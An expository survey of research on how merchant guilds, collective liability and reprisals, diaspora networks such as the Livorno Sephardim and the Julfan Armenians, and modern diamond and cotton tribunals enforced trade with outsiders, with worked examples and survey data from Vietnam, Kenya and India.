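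Rulers also welcomed foreign guilds as competitors for powerful local ones, and obtained help from them that was unrelated to market safety. For example, Edward III of England let the Hansa collect all the customs revenue from 1340 to 1343 in return for war loans.

### What would separate the two accounts

Greif accepts that guilds sought monopolies, and argues that a monopoly at home could help merchants abroad by giving members something to lose. He also says that newcomers could join by paying a fee, but Dessí and Ogilvie show that joining was often much harder. In several Catalan towns, for example, a candidate had to be a local resident, Christian by birth, and acceptable to two-thirds of the guild's council. But a guild could have both protected its members and kept others out, so the entry rules cannot show whether it protected them. Greif himself describes the later Hansa as a monopolist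 that crushed its rivals.

The volume of trade is better evidence, because a cartel raises its profits by selling less, whereas better protection should bring more goods to market. Greif notes that Catalan trade with Sicily grew within months after Catalan merchants gained privileges and a consul there in 1286. Genoese trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before a 1161 agreement promised the merchants security. It then rose to 1,057 lire, although the agreement cut customs duties only slightly.

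These figures show that merchants valued security, but not that they needed a guild to get it. Greif himself explains that the North African agreement held because the ruler and Genoa were political allies. Dessí and Ogilvie object that nobody has shown that promises to guilds made trade safer than promises to individual merchants. To test this, historians would have to compare similar ports where rulers made different kinds of promise, and count everybody's trade, because a monopoly can increase its members' business by taking it from others. Price data would also help, since a cartel should make imported goods more expensive and better protection should make them cheaper.

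The decline of guilds offers another test of whether they helped trade. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) dates their heyday to about 1000–1500, though some survived long past 1800. They weakened first in the most dynamic economies, as one would expect if they held trade back. But Greif expects guilds to fade where states became strong enough to protect merchants abroad, and these may have been the same places. A region where guilds collapsed before any state could replace them would be more informative. Foreign trade there should have shrunk if Greif is right and grown if Ogilvie is.

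### Merchants without a guild

On either account, a merchant without a guild was at a disadvantage. Greif stresses that a ruler could protect some merchants and rob others, as Bruges did after 1282. In von der Fehr and Harbord's model, the guild calls an embargo only when a city wrongs one of its own members, so a city could rob an unaffiliated merchant and lose only his future business, which was worth almost nothing to a busy port. Such merchants also had nobody to bargain for them. According to Dessí and Ogilvie, they paid the highest taxes in the ports of the eastern Mediterranean.

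Some merchants without a guild of their own traded as guests of another city's guild. Merchants from Messina in Sicily, who had no guild at Acre or Alexandria, asked to trade there as guests of the Pisans or the Catalans. Rulers came to dislike guest trading, because having more guilds brought them more payments and left each guild with less power. In 1257 the rulers of Acre made the guild from Ancona find and expel anyone who was only pretending to be from that city. The guilds also became wary of guests, since rulers increasingly punished a whole guild for one man's offence, and a guild had little control over a guest whose home was in another town.

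## Collective liability as a remedy for cheated outsiders

Rulers who punished a whole guild for one man's offence were using collective liability, which holds any member of a community answerable for another member's debt or fraud. The same practice could help a cheated outsider. In a charter of the early 1130s, King Henry I of England told anyone who owed money to a Londoner to pay it, or to come to London and prove that he owed nothing. If the debtor did neither, the Londoner could seize goods in the city from people of the debtor's borough, village or county.

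Collective liability gave innocent members of the debtor's community a reason to want him to pay, and they had a local court that could make him. In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, Greif calls this the community responsibility system and argues that it let merchants lend to strangers at a time when no court had power over both sides.

### From complaint to reprisal

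According to *The Economic History of Sovereignty* (Boerner and Ritschl, 2008), town statutes all over Europe required a creditor to go to the court where the debtor lived before he could retaliate against the debtor's fellow townsmen. If that court did not make the debtor pay, the creditor could go to his own town's court, which looked into the claim and asked the debtor's town for compensation, sometimes by a deadline. King James I of Aragon, for example, agreed with the rulers of Narbonne, in southern France, that his subjects could retaliate if Narbonne gave no satisfactory answer within twenty-one days.

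If the answer was unsatisfactory, the creditor's town could authorize a reprisal, which meant arresting any merchant from the debtor's town or seizing his goods. Florence recorded these decisions in a book on public display. By 1325 its chief administrator had to ask the commune, the self-governing body of citizens, twice for approval before acting. Merchants stayed away from a place where they might lose their goods, so trade between the two towns stopped. After a time the creditor's town announced a suspension of the reprisals and trade resumed, whether or not the creditor had recovered everything he claimed.

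### Why a biased court would act against its own member

Greif thinks most town courts served the local elite, and his model shows why such a court might still rule for a foreigner.

In the model, merchants from town A borrow from lenders in town B. A merchant never deals with the same lender twice, lenders know nothing about his past, and he trades for only a limited number of years. If the towns played no role, nobody would lend to him, because lenders would expect him to keep the money in his last year.

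Suppose that A has 20 merchants who trade in B. Each earns 10 pounds a year for five years, then retires. Four retire each year and four begin. A merchant in his last year borrows 100 pounds at 10 per cent interest and goes home without paying. He has no future trade to lose, but his neighbours do. Of the present merchants, 16 will still be trading next year, and 12, 8 and 4 in the three years after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, their future profits are worth 144 + 97 + 58 + 26, or about 326 pounds today.

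Town B demands 116 pounds, covering the 110 owed to the lender, the 2 he spent on his complaint and the 4 B's court spent checking it. A's court spends another 4 on its own check, bringing the total to 120 pounds. A would lose 326 by refusing B's demand. A's court fines the defaulter the full 120, leaving him worse off than if he had paid his debt, and B returns any goods it has seized. A's court considers only the profits of its own living members, and it treats the foreign lender fairly to protect those profits.

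In general, A's court will make its member pay if

value of future trade + goods at risk of seizure ≥ debt + interest + costs of the dispute

If only five merchants from A traded in B, with one retiring each year, their future trade would be worth about 81 pounds. A's court would then let the defaulter keep the money unless B could also seize at least 39 pounds' worth of goods. As trade grows, the threat of losing it becomes enough alone. Greif finds this change in the treaties. Florence's twelfth-century treaties threatened seizure, but by the early thirteenth century towns often gave foreign merchants time to leave first, and by the early fourteenth Florence normally allowed them a month. But even a busy trade could protect only debts below a certain size. A merchant from the larger group who defaulted on 400 pounds would have taken more than his town stood to lose.

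Town B might also be tempted to keep the goods it had seized. If its lenders earn 5 pounds more on each loan to A's merchants than they could elsewhere, their future loans to those merchants are worth about 163 pounds by the same calculation. B will return the goods if they would sell for less than that.

The two courts could also disagree honestly about whether the debtor had paid. If A always paid on demand, B could invent debts, and if B never retaliated, A would have no reason to pay. Some reprisals are therefore unavoidable in the model even when nobody has cheated. In 1238 Beatrice asked the Florentine court for a reprisal against Pisa over money she said the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her. Pisa refused to pay, and Florence granted her request. The two cities had foreseen such cases in a treaty of 1214, which allowed for retaliation if their judges could not agree.

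Courts could check a debt fairly easily because a borrower normally took back the written contract when he paid. Greif finds no evidence that towns used reprisals in disputes with overseas agents, whose reports were much harder to check. Collective liability would therefore have been little help to the owner of the flax in Palermo.

### The charters, treaties and court records

By 1256, towns with 65 per cent of England's urban population had charters that allowed and regulated these seizures. Of Florence's 44 surviving commercial treaties from before 1300, 33 mention the system. In some towns, including Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth, a debtor whose default led to the seizure of a neighbour's goods had to compensate the neighbour, or lose his own property and be expelled.

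Rules of this kind show what towns intended, so Greif also looks for signs that they acted on them. In Florence he finds 36 disputes, seizures or stoppages of trade between 1280 and 1298, about two a year, involving as many as 25 other cities. Of the 139 surviving letters on economic matters that the mayor of London wrote between 1324 and 1333, 59 mention collective liability. This is good evidence that officials took the threat seriously, but only about a quarter of the letters concerned commercial deals, and the others were about stolen goods and tolls.

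A lender also had to know where his borrower came from, but people had no reliable identity papers and forgery was common. Merchants from one town usually travelled and lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts, so a stranger who lived in the Sienese lodgings and had a Sienese scribe draw up his contract was probably from Siena.

### Why towns tried to abolish it

This way of identifying people worked less well as towns grew. Countrymen living near an English town could pass themselves off as townsmen, cheat a foreigner and go home, out of reach of the town's court. Townsmen could also disown one of their own. In 1275 the court of the St Ives fair held some Leicester merchants liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry. They swore he had never belonged to their community. Shortly afterwards Coventry appeared at the fair, admitted he was from Leicester, and sued his accusers for the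 damage they had done him.

Creditors may have been losing confidence by then. English merchants could pay to register a debt in the royal chancery. Registration put the debt under the common law and made the debtor's property security for it. Merchants registered one debt in 1257 and 43 in 1271. In Italy defaulters were fleeing their home towns, and between 1254 and 1298 Florence made at least twelve treaties that let each city detain the other's fugitives.

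When a debtor fled or had no money, his innocent neighbours bore the loss. Even students could lose their belongings over a countryman's debt, and those at Bologna were asking for immunity as early as 1155. Boerner and Ritschl add that collective liability encouraged merchants to take risks, because their neighbours guaranteed their debts without charging for it or monitoring what they did. Boerner and Ritschl think family firms and partnerships partly solved this problem, since partners who shared liability could monitor one another.

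Greif thinks rich merchants did most to end collective liability. They gained little from it because they could borrow on their own names and offer property abroad as security, and they had the most goods abroad for other towns to seize. After such men took control of Florence in the second half of the thirteenth century, the city made a series of treaties moving away from the system. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most cities of northern and central Italy agreed to abolish it. Reprisals continued in Italy for centuries, but mainly over robbery and other abuses of property, against which rich merchants still wanted protection. This fits Greif's explanation well, because a general dislike of punishing the innocent would have counted against these reprisals too.

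Early exemptions for large cities are weaker support for his view. London's merchants were exempted from liability for one another's debts in the 1130s, but London kept the right to seize other people's goods. Any town would have wanted those terms, so the exemption may only show that London was able to bargain for them.

England abolished collective liability for debt in the Statute of Westminster of 1275. According to a second statute, in 1283, merchants who had lent money had become poorer because they had no quick way to recover it. The statute set up a new procedure based on each debtor's own liability. But collective liability still appears in 55 of the London mayor's 159 economic letters from 1360–70, and Boerner and Ritschl find that its basic conditions lasted in much of Europe until the seventeenth or even eighteenth century. In Germany, where no ruler could provide a substitute,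 a creditor might hire a lord with a private army to collect from the debtor's town. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

### The dispute over reprisals at the Champagne fairs

Greif treats the Champagne fairs as an important example of the system. He points to the fair-wardens' power, from 1260, to ban a defaulter's compatriots. Edwards and Ogilvie regard these bans as a rare last step in a public legal process. The wardens had to send at least three letters before threatening a ban. The foreign authorities could then explain themselves or appeal to a higher court.

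The ban could also fall on a community to which the debtor did not belong. In 1299–1300 the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, whose court had refused to help, but took no action against the Florentines.

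Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that the bans explain the fairs' success. Florence once replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt, and merchants from Cahors attended in 1264 despite a ban. By 1260 the fairs had flourished for eighty years, yet such bans appear in the records only twice before then, once as a guarantee for a loan to the countess of Flanders and once over the robbery of merchants on the road.

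A few years earlier, Boerner and Ritschl had argued that reprisals were rare because towns feared losing their appeal as markets and so settled most disputes long before anyone retaliated. This explanation is reasonable for the years after 1260, and Edwards and Ogilvie concede that creditors would not have paid for the wardens' letters without some hope of success. It does not explain the previous eighty years, because there is no sign that anyone even threatened a ban over an ordinary commercial debt. Edwards and Ogilvie have the better case on Champagne, but their evidence counts for less elsewhere, since Henry I's charter and many of the Florentine treaties are older than 1260. They also accept that a merchant with an unpaid debt from the fairs could ask his own town to take reprisals at home.

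The disagreement over public law is smaller than it looks. Greif's town courts are also public bodies that can seize goods, and he describes the system as a mixture of law and reputation. The wardens needed foreign authorities to act against a debtor who had gone home, and tried to persuade those authorities by threatening their trade, much as a town does in Greif's model.

### Which outsiders could use it

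Collective liability protected cheated outsiders only if they belonged to a community that could retaliate and whose trade the cheat's community wanted.

A man without such a community could seldom get another one to act for him. Only Florentines could ask a Florentine court to seize foreigners' goods, and English charters likewise allowed a town to do so only in cases involving its own citizens. Greif argues that towns set this limit because taking up a quarrel between two foreigners put their own merchants' goods at risk abroad. The towns that held the great fairs mostly had no long-distance merchants of their own, so they could hear anybody's case without this risk.

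Greif suggests that the system may have existed only in Europe, because communities in the Muslim world did not govern themselves and Islamic law rejected collective liability for a Muslim community. But the Muslim officials who made local merchants cover a bankrupt colleague's debts to foreigners were also using collective liability, and foreigners there did not need their own towns to retaliate for them.

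The second condition failed when the cheat's community could do without the outsider's trade or was powerful enough to obtain an exemption. The men whom Thomas Coventry sued at St Ives had no defence, but they claimed that the court had no jurisdiction over them because they were Londoners, although they had just used the same court to make the merchants of Leicester answer for Coventry's debt.

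## Business archives of diaspora merchants who traded with outsiders

Collective liability depended on courts that would act on one another's demands. Jewish merchants in Livorno, a port in Tuscany, could expect no such help in Goa, on the west coast of India, because Portugal ruled Goa and banned Jews from its overseas territories. They could not even go there to sue a Hindu merchant who kept the diamonds he owed them. Yet for decades they sent coral to Goa and received diamonds in return. The letters of one of their firms survive, as do many papers of Armenian merchants from Persia, who traded just as widely but almost never entrusted their money to outsiders.

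### The view that shared ethnicity made trade possible

Historians use the term "trading diaspora" for a people who live scattered among others and trade over long distances. Philip Curtin popularized the term in the 1980s with *Cross-Cultural Trade in World History*. He took it from the anthropologist Abner Cohen, who described such a diaspora as a "moral community" that constrains its members' behavior. The economist Janet Landa similarly argued that where contract law is unreliable, middlemen from a single ethnic group have an advantage because they can better predict which of their fellows will keep a promise.

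Trivellato (2009) objects that historians in this tradition take trust within a diaspora for granted and seldom ask how its members dealt with anyone else. Calafat (2011), in *Familles, réseaux et confiance*, notes that the criticism also covers the idea of the "middleman minority", since historians too often confine such peoples to that role. Trivellato's *The Familiarity of Strangers* is about merchants who gave credit to people of another faith for years, or relied on them to sell goods on the other side of the world. It leaves aside quick sales between strangers, because a buyer who can inspect the goods and pay on the spot needs little trust.

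### Coral for diamonds

The firm of Ergas and Silvera belonged to two families of Sephardic Jews, descendants of the Jews of Spain and Portugal. It lasted from 1704 to 1746 and had a house in Livorno and a branch in Aleppo, Syria. Its own copies of 13,670 letters survive because a court seized them after the firm went bankrupt.

In January 1713 the firm sent about 48 pounds of cheap coral beads to Genoese merchants in Lisbon, whom two cousins had recommended. The Genoese were to ship the coral to Goa. Gopala and Nilea Camotim, Hindus of the Saraswat caste, would sell it there and send back diamonds, or good textiles if they could find no diamonds.

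An exchange like this normally took two or three years. The firm named no price because the price of coral in Goa depended on that year's catch and on which ships had arrived. It asked the Camotins to sell quickly and in keeping with their reputation, or to wait for the next convoy if the market was bad. The Camotins could easily have reported a low price, like the overseas agent with the flax in Palermo. But the firm went on ordering diamonds from Goa for another 21 years.

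The firm had little choice but to use outsiders in Goa. The Silveras once had their own trading house there, but the Inquisition had since driven out the converted Jews on whom such a business relied. It was also dangerous for converts in Lisbon to deal with Jews abroad. This fits Greif's model, in which a large commercial advantage can justify hiring an outsider.

The firm's choice of agents in Venice and Genoa is harder for Greif to explain, because it employed Christians there for years even though it had capable Jewish agents in both cities. Other Sephardic firms did the same. By 1760 Gabriel de Silva, a banker in Bordeaux, had twenty-five Christian correspondents and twelve Sephardic ones.

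### What kept the Camotins honest

The law did little to keep the Camotins honest. Livorno notaries drew up powers of attorney for Hindu agents. These documents helped the firm prove to an insurer or a customs house that a cargo was its own, but the firm never expected to use one to sue an agent. Trivellato surveyed the civil suits involving the Ergas families before the governor's court in Livorno between 1629 and 1799. The suits concerned inheritances, insurance, bankruptcies and unpaid bills, but never an agency contract as such.

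Future business was a stronger incentive. In 1724 the firm questioned the prices at which the Camotins had valued its coral and threatened to withhold orders. It also promised to recommend the Camotins to friends in London and Bahia, in Brazil, if the diamonds proved satisfactory. In 1727, when news and cargo failed to arrive, it asked an agent in Lisbon what his friends who had returned from Goa thought of Nilea. In 1729 a parcel of diamonds was worth 100,000 reis less than the Camotins' receipt stated, and the firm had the ship's captain questioned.

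At any one time, the core of the trade consisted of perhaps twenty firms in Livorno, about ten in Lisbon, and four or five families in Goa. Trivellato argues that this was enough people to spread useful news but too few for a cheat to rob one firm and move on to the next. The Lisbon Italians also had relatives and business in Livorno and Genoa, where disappointed Sephardim could make trouble for them.

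Custom also helped, because merchants of different faiths had come to write business letters in much the same form. The Camotins adopted European conventions. Trivellato thinks these shared forms made promises and warnings easier to understand and obliged strangers as much as fellow Jews. It is hard to tell how much this helped, since dishonest merchants could follow the same conventions.

Trivellato compares the arrangement to one of Greif's coalitions, though it crossed religious lines. The letters are good evidence of bilateral reputation, since the firm threatened to withdraw its own orders. There is less evidence that other firms would have withdrawn theirs too. The best example is Lazzaro Sacerdote of Genoa, who was Jewish but not Sephardic. In 1715 he sent the firm poor coral at a high price, then sent a second order too late for the fleet to India. Notaries' records in Genoa show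 no business between him and any Sephardim of Livorno after that year.

Trivellato cannot establish whether the firm had denounced Sacerdote, because no other letter books survive in Livorno. The firm later bought some cotton from him and asked him for news about coral, so its own boycott was incomplete.

The Goa trade ended because the firm turned to London and Madras in the 1740s, not because of dishonesty. British shipping was more reliable, and war had weakened Goa. But when Jews and converts lent Portugal 90 million reis for Goa's defence in 1742, the Camotins and Italians in Lisbon again linked the lenders to Goa.

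### Whether the outsiders were protected

The firm could also have cheated the Camotins, who were outsiders to the Sephardic network, but they probably had little to fear. They usually received the firm's coral before they sent any diamonds, so they could recover a debt from the next box of coral. They were also probably the richest family in Goa, and the Portuguese relied on them as tax collectors, translators and diplomatic advisers. A poorer family who had to send the diamonds first would have been at greater risk.

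Trivellato describes another reason a close-knit group might restrain members who cheat outsiders. Outsiders tend to judge the whole group by those members. Sephardic leaders tried to punish dishonest dealing because they worried about how Christians saw Jews. To protect the sect's good name, the English Quakers examined members who went bankrupt, and the historian Jacob Price found that Quakers had a high credit rating among non-Quakers as well as among themselves. Shared reputation works somewhat like collective liability, except that innocent members lose customers instead of goods. It should protect outsiders best where they can see the fraud and know which group the cheat belongs to.

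### How outsiders' terms differed from those of kin

The Camotins charged a commission of 5.5 per cent, and the Italians in Lisbon charged 3 per cent. On the later route, English officials in Madras customarily charged 7 per cent, while Sephardim in London charged as little as 1 per cent for simple local business. Greif's model predicts that outsiders cost more. These figures support it only weakly, because selling coral in India was much harder work than a simple transaction in London.

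A clearer difference was that the firm gave no Christian or Hindu agent a share in the partnership. Elijah Silvera, the partner who ran the Aleppo branch, could sign contracts that bound his partners in Livorno. Sephardim did not form long-term partnerships with non-Jews, which Trivellato attributes more to social custom than to law. A Hindu agent could therefore earn commissions for twenty years without gaining any claim on the capital. In northern Europe, however, the firm preferred capable Sephardim to its own relatives, so it did not simply rank people by kinship.

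### The diamond that helped ruin the firm

The associate who did the firm most harm was a Persian Jew, Agah Menasseh, who brought a diamond of about sixty carats to Aleppo in 1737. Elijah Silvera probably knew too little about him, since their families had never intermarried or served on the same community boards, and Menasseh spoke no Italian, Spanish or Portuguese.

Silvera and another Jewish family lent Menasseh the equivalent of 21,500 pieces of eight, the silver coins Livorno's merchants used for trade, and agreed to sell the stone in Europe. Under a 1740 contract, they would take it to as many as seven places, but Menasseh could veto any sale. If the stone had not sold by that November, he would owe them 44,000 pieces of eight.

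The best offer was 50,000. After paying the debt and 1,000 in commissions, Menasseh would have had 5,000 left, and the contract allowed the firm to deduct its travel expenses, which eventually reached about 6,600. He therefore had nothing to gain by selling at that price. In London he asked for 60,000 guineas, or about 270,000 pieces of eight.

In 1742 the firm's representative asked a court in The Hague to let him auction the stone. The court ruled for Menasseh, who had not broken the contract. The two sides then tried arbitration in Tuscany, where two of the three Jewish arbiters gave the firm control of the stone. Menasseh appealed to the public courts. Although he could not speak the language and the partners tried to get friendly judges appointed, he received a fair hearing at first. The partners eventually won, but the stone probably brought them no profit when it sold in 1749.

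By then the firm had been bankrupt for three years. War, plague in Aleppo and a fire in Smyrna (now Izmir) had also damaged its trade. Trivellato concludes that neither blood nor a shared religion guaranteed honesty. A follower of Landa could reply that Persian and Sephardic Jews were different ethnic groups, and that Silvera was wrong to treat Menasseh as a member of his own group. The case therefore counts against religion as a basis for trust more than against close social ties, which the two men lacked.

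The bankruptcy also gave kin an advantage over other creditors. Tuscan law made a bankrupt merchant, Jewish or Christian, repay his wife's dowry before his other debts. The partners' wives and widows claimed 32,550 pieces of eight, while the firm's debts came to about 22,200. Sephardic dowries included money from the husband's side, so they could shield more of his wealth than Christian ones usually did. The creditors were mostly Sephardim, but some were local artisans and workers. More than two-thirds of the creditors accepted repayment in instalments.

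### The Armenians of New Julfa

Aslanian (2006), in *Social capital, 'trust' and the role of networks in Julfan trade*, studied a more closed group. Shah Abbas I of Persia had forced Armenian silk merchants out of their home town, and in 1605 they founded New Julfa, a suburb of his capital, Isfahan. Their descendants traded from Amsterdam and Cádiz to Tibet and Manila. Aslanian estimates that the network had close to a thousand active members at any one time.

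Much of this trade used a contract called the commenda. An investor at home supplied money or goods to a travelling partner, who kept 20 to 30 per cent of the profit and had to return with exact accounts. In the 1760s, the Armenians of Astrakhan, in Russia, wrote down rules based largely on Julfan custom. Under these rules, a travelling partner who failed to show his account book faced up to a year in prison, where he would be whipped periodically and given little more than bread and water. The French traveller Jean-Baptiste Tavernier reported that partners who had done badly never came home.

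A travelling partner had to be an Armenian with family roots in New Julfa. Aslanian found no case in which Julfans hired a non-Armenian for this work, and very few in which they hired an Armenian from outside their own community. Those few came mostly from towns near the merchants' old home, such as Agulis. The Julfans therefore had a clearly defined membership, which historians have had trouble finding among the Maghribis.

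### How the merchants' assembly dealt with cheats

Gossip spread easily among the Julfans, who had their own courier network and whose priests in India sent home news of merchants along with church business. One merchant wrote to his brother that he would rather die than have his name struck from "the List", meaning the list of honest men. But Aslanian thinks gossip alone was not enough, because it could not make a cheat repay what he had taken.

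The Assembly of Merchants, made up of New Julfa's mayor and the heads of its twenty districts, was responsible for enforcing repayment. Julfans abroad held small courts of their own and sent home the cases they could not settle. In 1697 Vatan, a merchant in Madras, complained that his travelling partner, Mattos di Panos, had borrowed money in Madras and Bengal in Vatan's name and fled. The Julfans in Madras certified the papers and sent them to the Assembly. They asked it to arrest Mattos if he was in Julfa or, if he was not, to spread the news and make him come back to pay.

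The Assembly also passed on bad news. In 1746 a merchant in Julfa heard through it that a man named Sultanum had not paid a bill in Madras. The merchant warned an associate in Calcutta that he considered the money lost.

The historian Edmund Herzig doubted that the Assembly existed, because scholars had all relied on a history published in 1880. Aslanian shows that it did exist, using hundreds of documents from the cathedral archive in Julfa, some of which record its verdicts. How it enforced its decisions is less clear from the documents. Aslanian finds that it often made a culprit's relatives pay, and thinks it probably also used boycotts and shaming. The Persian state recognized the Assembly's authority, so the Julfans did not rely on private order alone.

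### What closure cost, and what outsiders could do

Julfans regularly bought from and sold to outsiders, and they borrowed from Indian moneylenders in Isfahan. They avoided giving outsiders tasks that involved controlling Julfan property out of the owner's sight. Of the hundreds of wills Aslanian examined, one drawn up in Canton named a Portuguese executor, and a letter mentions a Spanish executor for a will in Manila, but few Julfans lived in either place.

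Julfans did, however, invite foreign merchants to sit with them as judges where there were too few Julfans to form a court, as could happen in Tibet. A judge heard both sides in the open and so had less opportunity to cheat than a travelling partner, who might be alone with the money for years.

Aslanian describes the Assembly as a court for disputes among Julfans and gives no example of it taking up an outsider's complaint. A public court was the more obvious place for a quarrel between communities. Calafat (2015), in *Osmanli Speaking*, reports that two Armenians sued two Jewish diamond dealers in the commercial courts of Livorno and Pisa in 1624–26 after the theft of twenty-three diamonds. An Indian moneylender could also protect himself by refusing the next loan. But Julfans wrote most of the surviving papers to one another or to their own authorities, so a lender who gave up on a bad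 debt could easily be missing from them.

Closure also limited whom the Julfans could employ. Trivellato argues that the commenda reduced the risk of fraud but left them with fewer possible agents than the Sephardim had. London had hardly any Armenians in the 1740s, when it was becoming the centre of the diamond trade. In Livorno the Armenians never matched the Jews in the coral trade, partly because they were fewer and had weaker ties to Portugal and England. This is only suggestive evidence about closure, because the Armenians had also suffered other serious setbacks by then.

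Aslanian thinks the Julfans were rational to keep their network closed, because a larger and looser one would have been harder to watch. That explains why an individual merchant would prefer a Julfan partner, but it does not show that the group gained by never hiring outsiders. The Sephardim of Livorno were also a small group who married among themselves, and they still found reliable agents among Catholics and Hindus. Trivellato thinks their close ties even helped, because an agent who pleased one Sephardic firm could hope for business from the others.

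## Field studies of modern trading communities

Researchers can ask living traders why they stay honest, whereas Trivellato had to infer from a firm's letters why diamond sellers in Goa did. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) described how diamond dealers in New York settled their disputes largely outside the courts. Other researchers have surveyed traders in Vietnam, Kenya and India.

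### The New York diamond club

Around 1990, members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. The club had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. An applicant needed two years in the trade, and the club posted his photograph for ten days so that members could object. He then spent two years on probation, during which the board could remove him for any reason. The rules were easier for members' children and their spouses.

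Disputes between members had to go to the club's arbitrators, and the club fined or expelled anyone who went to court instead. Of about 150 complaints a year, thirty to forty went to judgment. The arbitrators gave no reasons, and if the loser paid promptly, the club kept the whole case secret. If he did not pay within ten working days, the club posted the decision with his photograph and informed the other exchanges in its twenty-member world federation.

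The secrecy gave the loser a reason to pay, since he could still protect his reputation. In Harbord's model, too, a cheat pays compensation to avoid exposure, but the group must also punish false accusers. The club's arbitrators did this when one dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it. They ordered the accuser to apologize publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

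The club could suspend or expel a member who still refused to pay. It used suspension more often, because an expelled dealer had little left to lose and might sue. Rabbinical courts could also ban an Orthodox dealer from the Jewish community. The club relied mainly on reputation, but a New York court could turn an award into an enforceable judgment. Winners rarely had to go to court, partly because doing so would have made the loser's default public.

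The club's rules protected members who dealt with outsiders better than they protected the outsiders. A visiting dealer could trade in the hall only if a member guaranteed his debts there. An outsider with a complaint against a member could ask the club to hear it, but only if the member consented. Bernstein found that members often consented, to avoid the cost and publicity of a lawsuit. A member who had cheated someone too poor to sue would have had less reason to agree.

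### The cotton tribunals

American cotton merchants gave outsiders somewhat better access. Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, describes two main tribunals, one of which hears disputes between merchants and textile mills. Each side's trade association appoints one of that tribunal's two arbitrators, who decide from documents with the parties' names removed. In 28 cases between 1975 and 1996, they never needed a third arbitrator to settle a disagreement. The associations send the opinions to all their members, again without names, so traders learn how the arbitrators apply the rules.

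The Memphis Cotton Exchange runs the other tribunal, mainly for disputes between merchants. Its ninety member firms typically handled about 75 per cent of the American cotton trade. The exchange can expel a member for ignoring an award or for refusing to arbitrate with a non-member who has a reasonable case. Unlike a diamond dealer, a member therefore cannot simply refuse to arbitrate such an outsider's claim.

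In 1995 the exchange set up a separate tribunal for disputes with non-members. The parties choose the arbitrators together, and either can have the tribunal order the other to produce evidence. The exchange's board disliked the evidence rule but adopted it because a lawyer advised that outsiders would otherwise think the tribunal unfair. The merchants and mills' tribunal was less generous to non-members, charging them at least $800 a case, while members paid $400 and got it back if they won.

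### How the diamond trade changed

In the late 1970s, the Gemological Institute of America began issuing certificates that graded polished diamonds. The certificates let people with little expertise enter the trade, and competition lowered prices. A larger change came from India. In *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, Richman (2008) describes how the Palanpuri Jains, a religious minority from Gujarat, combined old cutting skills with low wages and relatives abroad. By 2008, Indian workshops polished nine out of ten diamonds, and an Indian merchant had joined the board of New York's exchange.

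The Palanpuris, a community of Jain diamond merchants, also relied on private order. *Precious Resolution*, a study based on interviews in the trade, examines how they use arbitration among themselves. Trade between communities was a harder problem, because a Jewish dealer cheated by a Jain could not count on other Jains to shun the cheat. Richman argued that each community had an incentive to police its members' dealings with outsiders to protect its own reputation. He expected this policing to become harder as the communities grew and their members knew one another less well.

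In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman (2017) reported that diamond merchants had lost trust in one another and confidence in the industry's arbitration. This weakens the threat of publicity, since a dealer whose photograph goes up on the wall can say that the arbitrators were unfair, and others may believe him. The trade magazine JCK has reported efforts to restore confidence. In Israel, the industry decided to have a retired judge preside over arbitrations worth $400,000 or more. A lawyer who had handled many arbitrations, and who was not a neutral source, told the magazine that the New York club had restored its tribunal's credibility.

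### Credit between firms in Vietnam

Most private firms in Vietnam in the mid-1990s were only a few years old, and they had no long-established tribunals. In *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, McMillan and Woodruff (1999) surveyed 259 non-state firms in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. When they asked managers whether the courts could enforce a contract with a customer, 91 per cent said no.

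The measure of a supplier's trust in a customer was the share of the bill the customer could pay after delivery, which averaged 38 per cent across 224 relationships. The table gives the main differences in this share, after allowing for other features of the firms.

| Feature of the relationship | Difference in the share paid after delivery |
|---|---|
| Supplier first heard of the customer through other businesses | 10 to 20 percentage points more |
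| Supplier talked at least monthly with the customer's other suppliers | about 19 points more |
| The two had traded for two years | about 14 points more than at the start |
| Supplier's main competitor was within a kilometre | 11 to 16 points less |
| Supplier first heard of the customer through family | no reliable difference |

A customer without business connections started with less credit, but two years of reliable payment could increase it by about as much as an introduction would have at the start. The network also does not seem to have been based on ethnicity. Managers who spoke Chinese, a rough sign of ties to the ethnic-Chinese business community, gave no more credit than others.

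Business contacts might help a customer get credit because they vouch for him, or because they would punish him if he defaulted. McMillan and Woodruff reasoned that a recommendation should matter less as the supplier gets to know the customer, while a threat of punishment should keep its value. The benefit of visiting a customer before the first sale fell from ten points after one year to one point after three. The benefit of an introduction through other businesses grew from eight points after one year to thirteen after four. They concluded that networks were helping to punish defaulters. The evidence is indirect because they inferred the punishment from the amount of credit. The growth was also too small to distinguish from chance.

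### What outsiders pay in Kenya and India

In Kenya, the main disadvantage for outsiders was having to pay cash. Biggs, Raturi and Srivastava (2002), in *Ethnic networks and access to credit*, analysed a 1993 survey of 182 manufacturing firms and found that 58 per cent of firms with owners of Asian, mostly Indian, origin bought their main materials on credit, against 20 per cent of firms with African owners. Two-thirds of the African-owned firms also had no bank overdraft, so many had to pay for materials before they had anything to sell.

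The Asian-owned firms were larger and older on average, but this did not explain the whole gap. Among small firms of the same size, Asian-owned ones were still much more likely to get credit from suppliers. The estimates imply that the gap closed at about fifty workers. By contrast, Biggs and colleagues found that banks treated the two groups alike, after allowing for size, collateral, education and banking history. *Ethnicity and Credit in African Manufacturing* (1999) reports the same contrast between banks and suppliers in Kenya and Zimbabwe, and finds that suppliers also favoured men over women.

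Fafchamps, in *Ethnicity and Markets*, shows that suppliers could rationally refuse credit to people outside their reputation network, even without disliking them. But such networks may explain only a small part of the advantage that business owners of non-African descent had in getting supplier credit in Africa. *Ethnic Ties and the Provision of Credit* compares different suppliers of the same African firms. A firm was twice as likely to get credit from a supplier in its owner's community, yet these ties accounted for only 15 per cent of that advantage. The rest could reflect prejudice or differences between firms that the surveys did not measure.

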